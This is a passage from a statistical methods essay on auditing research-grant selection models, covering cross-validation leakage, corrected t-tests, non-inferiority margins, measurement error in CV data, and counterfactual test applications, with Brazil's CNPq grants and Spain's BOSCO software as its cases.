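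Gouveia and colleagues do not describe repeating their selection within each fold of the final comparison. Their 45 attributes give up to 133 features, because every attribute except years since the doctorate covers three periods. That many features would cross Roth's threshold if there were fewer than 1,330 records, but they don't report how many they had. Any leakage was probably smaller than in Sharma's experiment, since accepting or rejecting 28 blocks leaves less room for luck than picking 25 features from hundreds. Still, an advantage of even 0.01 from leakage could hide a loss of the same size.

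Using all the data to group the features into blocks is less of a concern, because that step didn't use the grant levels. Sharma and Roth both found almost no effect, on average, from steps that don't use the outcome, such as putting features on a common scale.

A related mistake is to try several shortened lists and report only the one that does best. Roth found that picking the best of ten models by their test results raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, compared with picking one at random. Roth attributes most of that gain to luck, though some came from real differences between the models. An auditor who tries thresholds of two, three and four votes for a consensus set also has to choose among them inside the training folds.

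### The Brazilian results before and after

Gouveia and colleagues retrained all six models on the consensus blocks for each task. These are the average AUCs over five folds:

| Model | Level 1 against 2: all features | Reduced set | Change | 1A against the rest: all features | Reduced set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.9062 | 0.9017 | −0.0045 | 0.9656 | 0.9676 | +0.0020 |
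| LightGBM | 0.9015 | 0.9083 | +0.0068 | 0.9613 | 0.9654 | +0.0041 |
| Random Forest | 0.8913 | 0.8933 | +0.0020 | 0.9412 | 0.9517 | +0.0105 |
| Extra Trees | 0.8901 | 0.8927 | +0.0026 | 0.9452 | 0.9566 | +0.0114 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.8354 | 0.8193 | −0.0161 | 0.8758 | 0.9262 | +0.0504 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8081 | 0.8016 | −0.0065 | 0.8898 | 0.9108 | +0.0210 |

The tree-based models barely changed. Three of the four improved slightly in the first task, and all four did in the second. Gouveia and colleagues conclude that there was no significant loss.

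Their tables show that the linear models' improvement was in identifying 1A researchers, and that both models got worse at separating level 1 from level 2. Their text, however, reports a surprising improvement in separating the two levels.

The p-values suggest that the tables are right and the text names the wrong task. Gouveia and colleagues tested the improvement with a one-tailed paired t-test, which gave p = 0.00494 for the support vector machine and p = 0.0777 for logistic regression. Both values are below 0.5, which is impossible in this test if the average has fallen.

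The second p-value would be impossible for the first task even if they had tested for a fall. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

*t* = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √5).

For logistic regression in the first task, the standard deviation of the AUC across folds was 0.0191 with all the features and 0.0291 with the reduced set. The standard deviation of the differences must be at least the gap between these two figures, 0.0100. The largest possible *t* is therefore 0.0065 / (0.0100/√5), or about 1.45, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.11. The reported p-value of 0.0777 is below this minimum, but it is compatible with the 1A results.

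The improvement at 1A could come from reduced overfitting. There are few 1A researchers, and a linear model with many features can easily fit noise, so removing features may help it. Selection leakage could produce a similar pattern, since Sharma also found a larger effect in logistic regression than in random forests. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

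### Correcting the t-test

An ordinary t-test assumes that the five differences are independent, but any two of the five training sets share three of their four folds. An auditor therefore needs the same correction here as for importance scores.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derive it from the correlation between splits. Let *S*² be the variance of the differences across *J* splits, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two of them. The ordinary test estimates the variance of the average as *S*²/*J*, but the right figure is

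*S*² × (1/*J* + *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)).

Nobody knows *ρ*, so Nadeau and Bengio use the share of cases in the test set as a stand-in. That turns the second term into the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases. With five folds, this ratio is 1/4:

- ordinary factor: 1/5 = 0.20
- corrected factor: 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45

The correction multiplies *t* by √(0.20/0.45) = 2/3. With five folds, the test has four degrees of freedom, so the reported p-values correspond to the *t* values below.

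| Model | Reported p | *t* | Corrected *t* | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.00494 | 4.62 | 3.08 | 0.018 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0777 | 1.75 | 1.17 | 0.15 |

The p-value for the support vector machine's improvement is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is much weaker. The corrected figures are only approximate, because Nadeau and Bengio derived their formula for repeated random splits, where test sets can overlap, and the test sets in five-fold cross-validation don't. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) describes a setting in which the correction overstates the variance. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2003) proves that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for all kinds of data.

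The correction can also be too small. Roth built 95% confidence intervals for the AUC of logistic regression on 1,761 datasets and compared them with the AUC on a large held-out sample. The uncorrected intervals contained that AUC 61% of the time, and the corrected ones 76%.

Comparing two similar models can be even harder. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) studied the lasso with two slightly different penalties. Confidence intervals for the accuracy of a single model worked well, but those for the difference between the two models were far too narrow, and more data doesn't necessarily fix this. A full model and a reduced model may also make nearly identical predictions, so comparing them could raise the same problem. Their proof doesn't cover tree-based models, but it is a good reason to confirm an important result on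 new people, such as researchers who first received a grant after the audit.

### Counting the comparisons

Six models and two tasks give twelve before-and-after comparisons. If the reduced sets made no difference and the twelve tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. (The tests aren't independent, because they use the same researchers, so the real figure is probably lower.)

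Holm's method is a common way to allow for this. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. The outcome for the support vector machine depends on how many tests the auditor counts:

| Tests counted | Ordinary p after Holm | Corrected p after Holm |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Twelve | 0.059 | 0.22 |

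It is fairer to count twelve comparisons, because Gouveia and colleagues chose to test the linear models after seeing that they had improved, and dismissed the other models because their differences were smaller. Looking at all twelve results and testing only the most striking ones carries the same risk of a chance finding as testing all twelve. A one-tailed test is also hard to justify, since they had already seen the direction of the change.

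They also dismissed the other comparisons too quickly. Significance depends on how much a difference varies between folds as well as on its size, so a small difference can be significant if it is nearly the same in every fold. More importantly, the audit's argument depends on showing no loss, but the paper only reports p-values for an improvement. It doesn't test the largest fall, which was 0.0161 for the support vector machine in the first task.

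### Why "no significant loss" is not enough

Testing for a loss would not have settled the question either, because noisy data can hide a loss. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends declaring a margin before the analysis and checking the whole confidence interval against it. To show non-inferiority, the interval has to rule out a loss as large as the margin. Equivalence also requires ruling out an improvement that large. An auditor checking a shorter list of criteria usually needs to show only non-inferiority.

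Here are two invented audits with five folds each and a margin of 0.01. Each difference is the reduced model's AUC minus the full model's.

| | Audit A | Audit B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences by fold | −0.030, +0.010, −0.020, +0.015, −0.010 | −0.009, −0.006, −0.008, −0.005, −0.007 |
| Average | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0192 | 0.0016 |
| Corrected standard error | 0.0129 | 0.0011 |
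| p-value for a loss | 0.31 | 0.001 |
| Lower limit | −0.035 | −0.009 |
| Non-inferior? | Not shown | Yes |

The corrected standard error is the standard deviation times √0.45. The lower limit is the average minus 2.132 of these standard errors, where 2.132 is the one-sided 95% t value for four degrees of freedom.

The loss in Audit A is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of 0.035, more than three times the margin. Audit B has a statistically significant loss that is small enough to accept. An auditor who relied on the ordinary significance test would wrongly approve the list in Audit A and reject the one in Audit B.

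Testing only for a significant loss also gives an auditor who wants to report "no loss" a reason to use poor data, because fewer researchers and noisier features make a loss harder to detect. In a non-inferiority test, the same weaknesses make non-inferiority harder to show. The Nadeau–Bengio correction has the same effect on each test because it increases the standard error.

Gouveia and colleagues could run the non-inferiority test from the ten AUCs for each model and task, five from before the list was shortened and five from after. The published averages and standard deviations aren't enough, because they don't show how much the difference varied from fold to fold.

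Repeating the cross-validation with new folds helps only a little. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) gives the corrected formula for repeated folds. With ten repeats of five folds, the factor falls from 0.45 to 1/50 + 1/4 = 0.27. More repeats cannot bring it below 0.25, so greater precision than that requires more people.

How many depends on the margin. Hong and colleagues give an approximate sample size for comparing two trained models on new data:

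number of records ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × *V* / (expected difference + margin)².

*V* measures how much the difference varies, allowing for repeated records, and the two constants correspond to a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the reduced model and an 80% chance of accepting it when the expected difference is correct. If the auditor expects no difference, halving the margin quadruples the number of records. In one of their simulations, which used a margin of 0.01 and 100 records per person, the formula asked for 72 people. The test then succeeded in 80.2% of 1,000 trials, almost exactly as planned. (They measured accuracy with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Their formulas cover measures of this kind but not AUC, for which an auditor could resample researchers instead.)

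### Choosing the margin

Published margins vary widely. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) uses 0.05 in a similar comparison, between a model given a few structured fields and one given the whole input. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses 0.005, partly because results differed by about that much between random seeds.

The choice of margin would matter for the Brazilian results. Every average fall in the table is smaller than 0.05, but the falls for both linear models in the first task are larger than 0.005. XGBoost's fall of 0.0045 is just under 0.005, but its confidence interval would almost certainly extend beyond that margin.

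The margin is easier to judge as a share of applicants. Suppose the full model ranks a group of selected applicants above everyone unselected, while the reduced model ranks them above only half. If the group makes up 2% of those selected and nobody else moves, the AUC, which is the share of pairs of one selected and one unselected applicant that are ordered correctly, falls by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A margin of 0.05 would allow the same drop for 10% of selected applicants, which seems too generous for a list of criteria that decides people's careers.

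An auditor who can't justify a particular margin can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different question. That would be about 0.035 for Audit A and just over 0.009 for Audit B. Readers can then decide whether a loss of that size matters.

### A redundant criterion may still count

If a reduced set of criteria passes a strict non-inferiority test, the auditor can say that the dropped criteria are redundant for predicting the selections, but the committee may still have used them. In the scholarship scheme, for example, a set without the national exam could pass because school marks nearly duplicate it, even though the formula gives both equal weight.

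The Brazilian results give a similar reason for caution. The bibliographic block alone nearly matched the whole selected list, and so did years since the doctorate alone. If matching the full list showed that the committee ignored everything else, the first result would suggest that it ignored seniority and the second that it ignored publications, which can't both be true.

A simple extra check is to train a model on the dropped features alone. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the model can find little information in those features. An AUC of 0.8 would mean that they are informative, and that the reduced set performs as well without them only because it contains the same information. Gouveia and colleagues don't report this check. Redundancy is a less likely explanation for patents and software, because these features hardly correlated with anything outside the technology criteria.

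Even so, the test could miss a criterion that decides only a few cases. By the calculation above, a margin of 0.01 would allow two in every 100 level 1 researchers to owe their level entirely to patents. To look for them, the auditor can list the researchers whose scores change most between the full and reduced models and check whether they hold more patents than the rest. This works only if their CVs mention the patents.

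Redundancy is also a weak argument for shortening the rules, even if a shorter list describes past grants well. If CNPq stopped counting student supervision because publications predict the same outcomes, researchers would have less reason to supervise students, and the correlation that made supervision redundant might disappear.

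## Telling an ignored criterion from a badly measured one

Gouveia and colleagues found no sign that patents or registered software affect a computer scientist's grant level. A committee that ignored them would produce this result, but so would a committee that counted them if the data recorded them badly. The first would be a policy gap, a real difference between the written and the effective criteria. The second would be a measurement artefact. An auditor can check each of the possible explanations:

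| Why a criterion may look unused | Check |
|---|---|
| Applicants leave it off their forms | Compare a sample of forms with an outside register |
| The evidence is only in free text | Have two people code a sample of the text without seeing the decisions |
| The feature is a poor stand-in for the criterion | Try other features, chosen in advance |
| Too few people have it | Count them, and work out how large an effect the test could find |
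| Everyone in the data has about the same amount | Tabulate it, and add unsuccessful applicants |
| The rule was different at the time | Match each decision to the text then in force |
| The decision-makers ignored it | Rule out the other explanations, then simulate a committee that follows the rule |

A criterion can also look unused because it overlaps with another, as school marks and exam results do in the scholarship scheme.

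### How bad records shift the weights

Suppose a committee scores researchers by adding student training and publications, each with a weight of 1. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation *r* is 0.6. The auditor has exact publication figures, but the training figures include random errors. The reliability *λ* of the training figures, the share of their variance that is real, is 0.4, so their recorded variance is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

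An auditor who fits a regression to the scores will get weights of about 0.30 for training and 1.42 for publications. To see why, let *β*ₜ and *β*ₚ be the committee's weights for training and publications, and let *b*ₜ and *b*ₚ be the weights that the regression finds. Regression chooses weights so that its errors have no correlation with any recorded feature. Each feature must therefore have the same covariance with the predictions as with the real scores:

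- for recorded training: *b*ₜ/*λ* + *r* × *b*ₚ = *β*ₜ + *r* × *β*ₚ
- for publications: *r* × *b*ₜ + *b*ₚ = *r* × *β*ₜ + *β*ₚ

The second equation gives *b*ₚ = *β*ₚ + *r*(*β*ₜ − *b*ₜ). Substituting this into the first and solving for *b*ₜ gives

*b*ₜ = *β*ₜ × *λ*(1 − *r*²) / (1 − *λr*²),

*b*ₚ = *β*ₚ + *β*ₜ × *r*(1 − *λ*) / (1 − *λr*²).

With the figures above, *b*ₜ is 0.256/0.856 = 0.30, and *b*ₚ is 1 + 0.36/0.856 = 1.42. Training loses weight because its record is noisy, and publications gain weight because they help predict the real training that the record misses. The next table shows what happens at other levels of reliability. The last column is the rise in average squared error when the auditor removes training from the inputs and retrains the model.

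| Reliability of training record | Weight found for training | Weight found for publications | Loss from dropping training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.42 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 1.52 | 0.09 |
| 0 (no record) | 0 | 1.60 | 0 |

At a reliability of 0.4, dropping publications would cause a loss of 1.73, nine times the loss from dropping training, although the committee gives them equal weight. Collecting data on more researchers doesn't help, because it only makes the regression's estimates of the wrong weights more precise.

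The same error can make an unused factor look important. Suppose the committee looks only at training, and the second feature is seniority, measured as years since the doctorate, with a true weight of zero. The formulas still give training 0.30, but they give seniority 0.42. Part of the difference is due to scale, since the noisy training figures are more spread out. Per standard deviation, the weights are 0.47 and 0.42. Some of seniority's apparent influence in the Brazilian audit could come from this error, because a doctorate date is easier to record correctly than a lifetime of supervision. Tree-based models don't have weights like these, but they also rely on an accurate record in place of a noisy one when the two overlap.

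An auditor who knows the reliability can invert the first formula. The correlation in the data is 0.6 × √0.4, or about 0.38, so the auditor divides by √0.4 to recover 0.6. The auditor then multiplies the weight for training, 0.30, by 0.856/0.256, or about 3.3, to get 1. But the correction also multiplies the margin of error by 3.3, so 0.30 ± 0.10 becomes 1.0 ± 0.33, even before allowing for doubt about the reliability.

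### Missing entries and free text

Leaving things off a CV is a different kind of error, since few people list patents they don't have. Suppose 10% of researchers have a patent and half of them list it, regardless of their level. Only about 5% of those who list none have one, so comparing the two groups still shows about 95% of a patent's effect. The main drawback is that only half as many people appear to have patents, which makes the effect harder to detect.

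Omissions distort the comparison much more when they depend on rank. Suppose 40 of 100 senior researchers (level 1) and 20 of 100 junior researchers (level 2) have patents. If half of the senior patent holders leave theirs out and all the junior ones list theirs, the records will show 20 patent holders in each group. The auditor should therefore look up a sample of researchers from each level in a patent register and compare the shares of patents missing from the records.

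Gouveia and colleagues suggest under-reporting as a possible reason for the weak results on technology. However, the committee reads the same CVs as the auditor. Under CNPq's rules for 2024 to 2026, the computer science committee uses a copy of the CV frozen on the day of application, and any achievements that applicants highlight must also appear there. If a patent isn't on the CV, the committee probably won't know about it unless the research proposal mentions it. Under-reporting might therefore explain why the committee gave patents little weight, but it would not cause the auditor to miss a large weight. The remedy would be for CNPq to ask applicants to complete their CVs, not to change how the committee judges.

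The audit didn't use those frozen copies, though. Gouveia and colleagues took their features for grants dating back to 2002 from a copy of the CV platform collected in 2025. A researcher may have added an old patent years after the committee's decision, or deleted an entry that the committee saw. The audit also matched grant holders to CVs by name, institution and research area, which can fail when people share a name or change jobs. CNPq's physics committee asks applicants to register for researcher identifiers because of this problem with names. An auditor can estimate the error rate by checking 100 randomly chosen matches by hand.

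*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, by Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), presents a method that can help find uneven recording. It searches for groups in which a feature is much more or less important than in the whole dataset. In the COMPAS data, the number of previous offences was much more important for a group made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. Chang and colleagues suggest investigating whether the police treat these men differently, which could distort the record of offences. In the grant data, patents might matter only at universities whose staff help researchers to update their CVs. That would point to a recording problem, although patents could also be more valuable at those universities.

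Company creation and social impact appear only in free text. To measure them, an auditor could have two people separately score the text for 100 researchers, without knowing anyone's level. The correlation between their scores estimates the reliability for the correction above. This estimate accounts only for disagreement between the readers, not for what the researchers left out. A language model could then score the remaining CVs, provided the auditor checks its scores against the human ones.

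### Poor stand-ins and small numbers

The audit identifies high-impact venues by average citations, which may well be a poor stand-in for the committee's own judgment. The committee may go by reputation instead, and the most respected conference in a small field may have modest citation figures. To check this, the auditor could ask former committee members to list the best venues in their fields, then count papers in those venues and rerun the test. The auditor should choose two or three stand-ins in advance and correct for the number tried.

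Testing whether a rare achievement affects selection takes a large dataset. Suppose 20% of 1A researchers had patents, compared with 10% of other grant holders. With only seven researchers at 1A, as in the 2022 round, there would be a 58% chance that at most one of them had a patent, so nobody could distinguish this from no difference. The audit pools many rounds, but it doesn't report the counts needed to tell whether that gives it enough cases.

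### Studying only the winners

Because the audit covers only grant holders, a minimum shows up in its data if it rises with the level, but not if it is the same for every level. In CNPq's computer science rules for 2021 to 2023, for example, a level 2 researcher needed at least two completed master's or doctoral supervisions, and the four upper levels needed five, six, seven and eight. These rules are a written reason to expect the graduate training block to separate the levels, at least in those years.

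Selection can also hide a criterion that has no minimum. In this invented example, applicants need either many papers or many patents to get a grant:

| Papers | Patents | Applicants | Share who get a grant | Share of holders at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | 100 | 100% | 60% |
| Many | Few | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Few | Many | 100 | 100% | 40% |
| Few | Few | 100 | 0% | – |

Among grant holders, half of those with many patents are at level 1, and so are half of those with few, so a model given only patents would have an AUC of 0.5. Yet having many patents raises an applicant's chance of getting a grant from 50% to 100%, and for people with many papers it raises the chance of level 1 from 50% to 60%. The effect on level disappears across all grant holders because those with few patents all got their grants on the strength of their papers. Training a model on the dropped features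 alone is therefore a weaker check when the data include only grant holders.

Gouveia and colleagues think the balance between conference and journal papers may have failed because every grant holder already meets the limit of one conference paper for every three journal articles. But the wording suggests that the limit may only restrict how many conference papers count towards the required number of publications. Someone with six journal articles and 30 conference papers, a ratio of five conference papers to each article, would then have eight countable publications, which was enough for level 1C in 2021 to 2023. The auditors could settle this by tabulating the ratio for the grant holders in their data. If it varies widely, the explanation can't be that everyone meets the limit.

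The best remedy is to add the unsuccessful applicants. According to its technical note, CNPq's data panel separates successful from unsuccessful proposals and can filter them by committee and year, back to 2013 for these grants. An auditor would still need individual records to match applicants with their CVs. The unsuccessful group also includes people whom a committee approved but ranked too low to fund, so the auditor should ask CNPq to distinguish them from people whom the committee rejected.

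### Which rules were in force

The rules that the audit tests are newer than every grant in its data. Comparing those rules with the computer science committee's two previous texts, from CNPq (2020) and from the CNPq document for 2021 to 2023, shows how much had changed:

| | 2018–2021 | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, lowest first | 2, 1D, 1C, 1B, 1A | 2, 1D, 1C, 1B, 1A | C, B, A |
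| Years of regular output | 6, 8, 10 and 12 for 1D to 1A | 10 for every level 1 grant | 10 for B and A |
| Minimum publications | At least one in a good international journal for level 2 | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5, 8, 10 |
| Conference papers | No ratio | One for every three journal articles | One for every three journal articles |
| Work outside computer science | No limit | At most 20% | At most 20% |
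| Patents, software, new companies | Not named, but "contribution to innovation" counts | Examples of optional highlights | Separate criteria |
| Social impact of projects | Not named | Not named | A criterion |

The computer science committee's own criteria did not list patents as a separate item until after the last grant in the data. From 2021 to 2023, applicants could highlight up to ten achievements of many kinds, including patents. A researcher could fill all ten places with papers, so the committee could have followed these criteria even if patents had little effect on the levels.

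However, the committee was not entirely free to ignore patents. A general CNPq regulation of 2015, which the social science committee summarises in CNPq's rules for 2021 to 2023, required every committee's criteria to cover scientific, technological and innovative contributions, "including patents". So an auditor could still ask whether computer scientists' patents counted for enough after 2015. The same regulation left social impact to each committee's discretion, and the computer science committee would not have broken its published criteria for 2018 to 2023 if social impact had no effect on its selections.

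The older texts also change the meaning of the audit's finding on seniority. The audit was meant to estimate the implicit weight the committee gives to seniority, but some of that weight was explicit. Between 2018 and 2021, a researcher needed six years of regular output for level 1D and twelve for level 1A. The committee expected the number of students supervised by a 1C researcher to match the time since the doctorate. It also described level 2 as the starting level in almost every case. Regular output can begin before the doctorate, so years of output aren't the same as years since the doctorate, but the two will be closely related. Career length should therefore help to separate the levels even among researchers who have passed the eight-year minimum.

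All three texts also mention a "hysteresis curve", the committee's name for considering a researcher's accumulated output as well as their most recent output. In the 2018 to 2021 version, someone with a good record could receive a further grant period to recover their productivity. A committee that follows this rule will keep some senior people whose recent output is low, which could help explain why Albertini and Backes found that researchers at higher levels had not published more papers recently.

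The audit also found effects that the earlier rules don't explain. The share of work outside computer science helped separate level 1 from level 2, but the 2018 to 2021 text doesn't include the 20% limit. The warning about networks of researchers who repeatedly co-author one another's papers appears only in the newest version. The committee may have applied these standards informally before writing them down, or the features may have had an effect for another reason.

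An auditor can use a change in the rules as a test. If the committee follows its written rules, the 20% limit should matter more after 2021 than before, while criteria that didn't change should matter about as much in both periods. The auditor could check this by running the audit separately for each period, although only a few rounds of grants came after the change. The auditor would also have to find the rules for 2002 to 2017 before drawing conclusions about those years.

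### Simulating a committee that follows the rules

The strongest general check is to invent decisions that obey the rules, and see whether the audit detects the criterion in them. If it doesn't, its failure to detect the criterion in the real decisions means little. For patents, the steps would be:

1. Estimate each researcher's true record from the flawed one. If the register shows that CVs list half of all patents, add patents at random until the total doubles, using the rates of omission found at each level.
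2. Write the rules as a program that gives patents a definite weight, and score the researchers on their estimated true records.
3. Add random variation to represent the research proposal and the committee's judgement. Use enough that models predict the simulated levels about as well as they predict the real ones.
4. Assign the levels by score, with the same number of people at each level as in the real data.
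5. Run the whole audit on these simulated levels, using the original flawed CVs and leaving out whatever the real audit left out.
6. Repeat this a few hundred times with new random draws, then do it again with the weight for patents set to zero.

Suppose the audit detects an effect of patents in 95% of the simulations in which the committee counts them, and in 2% of those in which it ignores them. Failing to detect an effect is then about 20 times as likely if the committee ignores patents as if it counts them (98% against 5%). If the audit detects an effect in only 30% of the simulations in which the committee counts patents, a failure is only 1.4 times as likely (98% against 70%), which is hardly any evidence that the committee ignores them.

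A simpler calculation shows how quickly poor records can reduce the chance of detection. Assume there are 185 researchers, as in the 2022 round, and the committee's score is publications, plus patents times their weight, plus random judgement. The three parts are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 before weighting. The table gives the approximate chance that patents are significant at the 5% level in an ordinary regression.

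| Weight for patents (publications = 1) | Perfect records | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost 100% | 98% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 40% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 14% | 7% |

If patents should count half as much as publications, finding no effect of patents is strong evidence that the model ignores them, even when the patent measure has a reliability of 0.4, but if they should count a tenth as much, it is weak evidence even with perfect records. The real chances of detecting an effect would probably be lower, because grant levels contain less information than exact scores and patents are rare and unevenly spread.

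The main difficulty is choosing the weight, because none of the three computer science texts gives one for patents. An auditor would have to try several and report the smallest that the audit can reliably detect. The report could then say, for example, that "the committee gave patents less than a fifth of the weight of publications", and readers could judge whether that breaks the rules. The simulation also depends on the assumed rates of omission, so the check against a patent register should come first.

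An audit of a different committee could provide a real-life comparison. CNPq's biotechnology committee gives technology 25% of the mark and recommends one, three and five technological products for levels C, B and A. It takes patent filings and granted patents from the same CV platform. If an audit of its funding awards from 2024 onwards found no effect of patents, the method or the CV data would be at fault. If it did find an effect, the CV fields can be good enough to detect one, but computer scientists may still fill them in less carefully than biotechnologists, who have more to gain from it.

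### When reviewers score each criterion

Much of this uncertainty disappears when the decision-makers record how well each candidate meets each criterion. For many years, reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave grant applications separate scores from 1 (best) to 9 (worst) for significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment, as well as an overall impact score. An auditor can compare the criterion scores with the overall score, without guessing from a CV how highly the reviewers rated an investigator.

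In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes for National Institutes of Health Peer-Reviewed Applications* (2016), Eblen, Wagner and colleagues compared criterion scores with overall scores and funding outcomes for over 123,700 applications from 2010 to 2013, including those that failed. The approach score was the main predictor of both the overall score and funding, followed by significance. In *NIH Peer Review* (2016), Lindner, Vancea and colleagues found that all five criteria were related to the overall score, and that an application needed good scores on all of them to do well overall.

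These findings can both be true. If most applicants work at well-equipped institutions, environment scores will vary little and predict little, even though a bad score would ruin an application's chances. NIH also set no fixed weights for the criteria, so approach can have a large influence without breaking any rule.

The same reviewer gives the criterion scores and the overall score, so a reviewer who likes an application may raise every score to match. The criteria will then seem to explain a judgement that came first. Criterion scores also don't show whether reviewers judged each criterion fairly. In *NIH peer review: Criterion scores completely account for racial disparities in overall impact scores* (2020), Erosheva, Grant and colleagues compared preliminary scores for Black and white applicants. They found little evidence that reviewers disadvantaged Black applicants when combining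 the criterion scores into an overall score. The racial gap in overall scores was already present in the criterion scores, and studying how reviewers combine those scores can't show whether it reflects bias or differences between the applications.

Something similar may be possible for Brazilian grants. Under CNPq's rules for 2021 to 2023, the computer science committee marked scientific output and training separately, and applicants needed at least 7 on each. If CNPq still has those marks, they would be far better evidence of how much training mattered than the number of supervisions is. The same rules made the outside reviewers' opinions the basis of the judgement, so an auditor should request those too.

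### Deciding what to report

An auditor can work down this table and stop at the first row that applies. The auditor should choose the threshold, which is 90% here, before running the simulation.

| Result of the checks | What to report | Example from the Brazilian audit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule in force named the criterion | Not a test of the written rules | Social impact in 2018–2023 |
| The data contain nothing that represents it | Undetermined, for lack of data | Merit of the research proposal |
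| It hardly varies among the people studied | Undetermined until the data include unsuccessful applicants | Any minimum shared by all levels |
| It passes once the auditor repairs the records or uses a better stand-in | Stated and used; the apparent gap was a measurement artefact | Possibly papers in high-impact venues |
| The audit finds it in fewer than 90% of simulations that follow the rule | Undetermined, with the smallest weight that the audit could detect | Possibly patents after 2015; nobody has published the simulation |
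| The audit finds it in at least 90% of those simulations, but not in the real decisions | Stated but apparently unused: evidence of a policy gap | None so far |

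## Changing applications to test the model directly

An auditor who can query a selection model can test whether a patent affects its answer by submitting the same application twice, once with the patent and once without. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference between the two answers must come from the patent. Past grants alone may never show whether a patent would have mattered, because nobody can rerun an old committee meeting with a changed CV.

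Controlled changes to applications can also avoid the problems that make past records hard to interpret, such as overlapping criteria, missing entries and too few borderline cases. However, the results apply only to the model and don't show how a committee decides.

### Building the applications

1. Write several complete, realistic applications to start from. Some should succeed easily, some should fail, and some should be close to the cut-off.
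2. For each clause of the rules, write down how the answer should change before submitting anything.
3. Change one criterion at a time and keep the rest of the application identical.
4. Put cases on both sides of every threshold, as close to it as the units allow.
5. Change criteria in combination, because one clause may matter only when another condition holds.
6. Change details that should not matter, such as the applicant's home district or the order of the sections.
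7. Submit each application several times if the model's answers can vary.
8. Compare each answer with the one that the rules require.

Testing every combination is practical only for a short list of criteria. Five criteria with three values each have 243 combinations, but ten have 59,049. With ten, an auditor could instead vary two at a time, which takes at most 405 applications for each starting point. This would miss a fault that appears only when three criteria change together.

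### A pass mark and a cap

Suppose the scholarship foundation adopts more exact rules. An applicant's total is the school mark out of 100, plus up to 20 points for financial need, plus one point for every ten hours of volunteering, up to ten points. Applicants with a total of at least 85 get an award, but nobody with a school mark below 60 can have one. The foundation's model has learned to add up the points, but it has learned neither the pass mark nor the cap on volunteering. These are the results of nine test applications, with the totals in brackets:

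| School mark | Need points | Hours | Rules | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 50 | Award (85) | Award (85) |
| 59 | 10 | 50 | Reject (74) | Reject (74) |
| 60 | 10 | 50 | Reject (75) | Reject (75) |
| 70 | 10 | 100 | Award (90) | Award (90) |
| 70 | 10 | 150 | Award (90) | Award (95) |
| 59 | 20 | 100 | Reject (below pass mark) | **Award (89)** |
| 60 | 20 | 100 | Award (90) | Award (90) |
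| 65 | 9 | 100 | Reject (84) | Reject (84) |
| 65 | 9 | 150 | Reject (84) | **Award (89)** |

The first five applications change one criterion at a time, and the model makes the right decision on all of them. Marks of 59 and 60 are on either side of the pass mark, but with only 50 hours and 10 need points, both applicants would be rejected anyway. The missing pass mark changes a decision only when the applicant is strong in everything else, and the missing cap does so only when the capped total is just below 85. An auditor who can see the model's totals would find the missing cap sooner, because the total rises from 90 to 95 in the fifth application when it should stay at 90.

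The auditor can also find the model's own threshold. The auditor keeps need and volunteering at their maximum, submits a mark of 50, then 75 or 25 depending on the model's decision, and keeps halving the range. Seven submissions are enough to find the threshold to the nearest mark, if there is only one threshold. Here the search would show that awards start at 55, where the total reaches 85, instead of at 60.

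### Spain's BOSCO software

BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills in Spain, had a fault that appeared only with certain combinations of circumstances. It applies rules written by programmers and was not trained on past cases. The decree behind the discount (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2017) sets income limits but exempts certain groups from them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, BOSCO automatically rejected people, such as a widowed pensioner, who applied on grounds of low income but earned too much, even if they qualified on other grounds. The software and the wider process produced over half a million refusals, but AlgorithmWatch doesn't say how many were due to this fault.

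The non-profit Civio discovered the problem through complaints. Its *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) describes dozens of calls from people the program had wrongly rejected, and documents from the authorities that confirmed the errors. Four test applications could have exposed the fault: an income above or below the limit, each with and without another ground for the discount. Under the decree, only the applicant with an income above the limit and no other ground should fail.

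The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court ruling that decided the case, says that in 2019 Spain's transparency council gave Civio access to the results of the ministry's tests comparing BOSCO with its functional specification. Such tests can't reveal a mistake in the specification, so an auditor should take the expected answers from the law.

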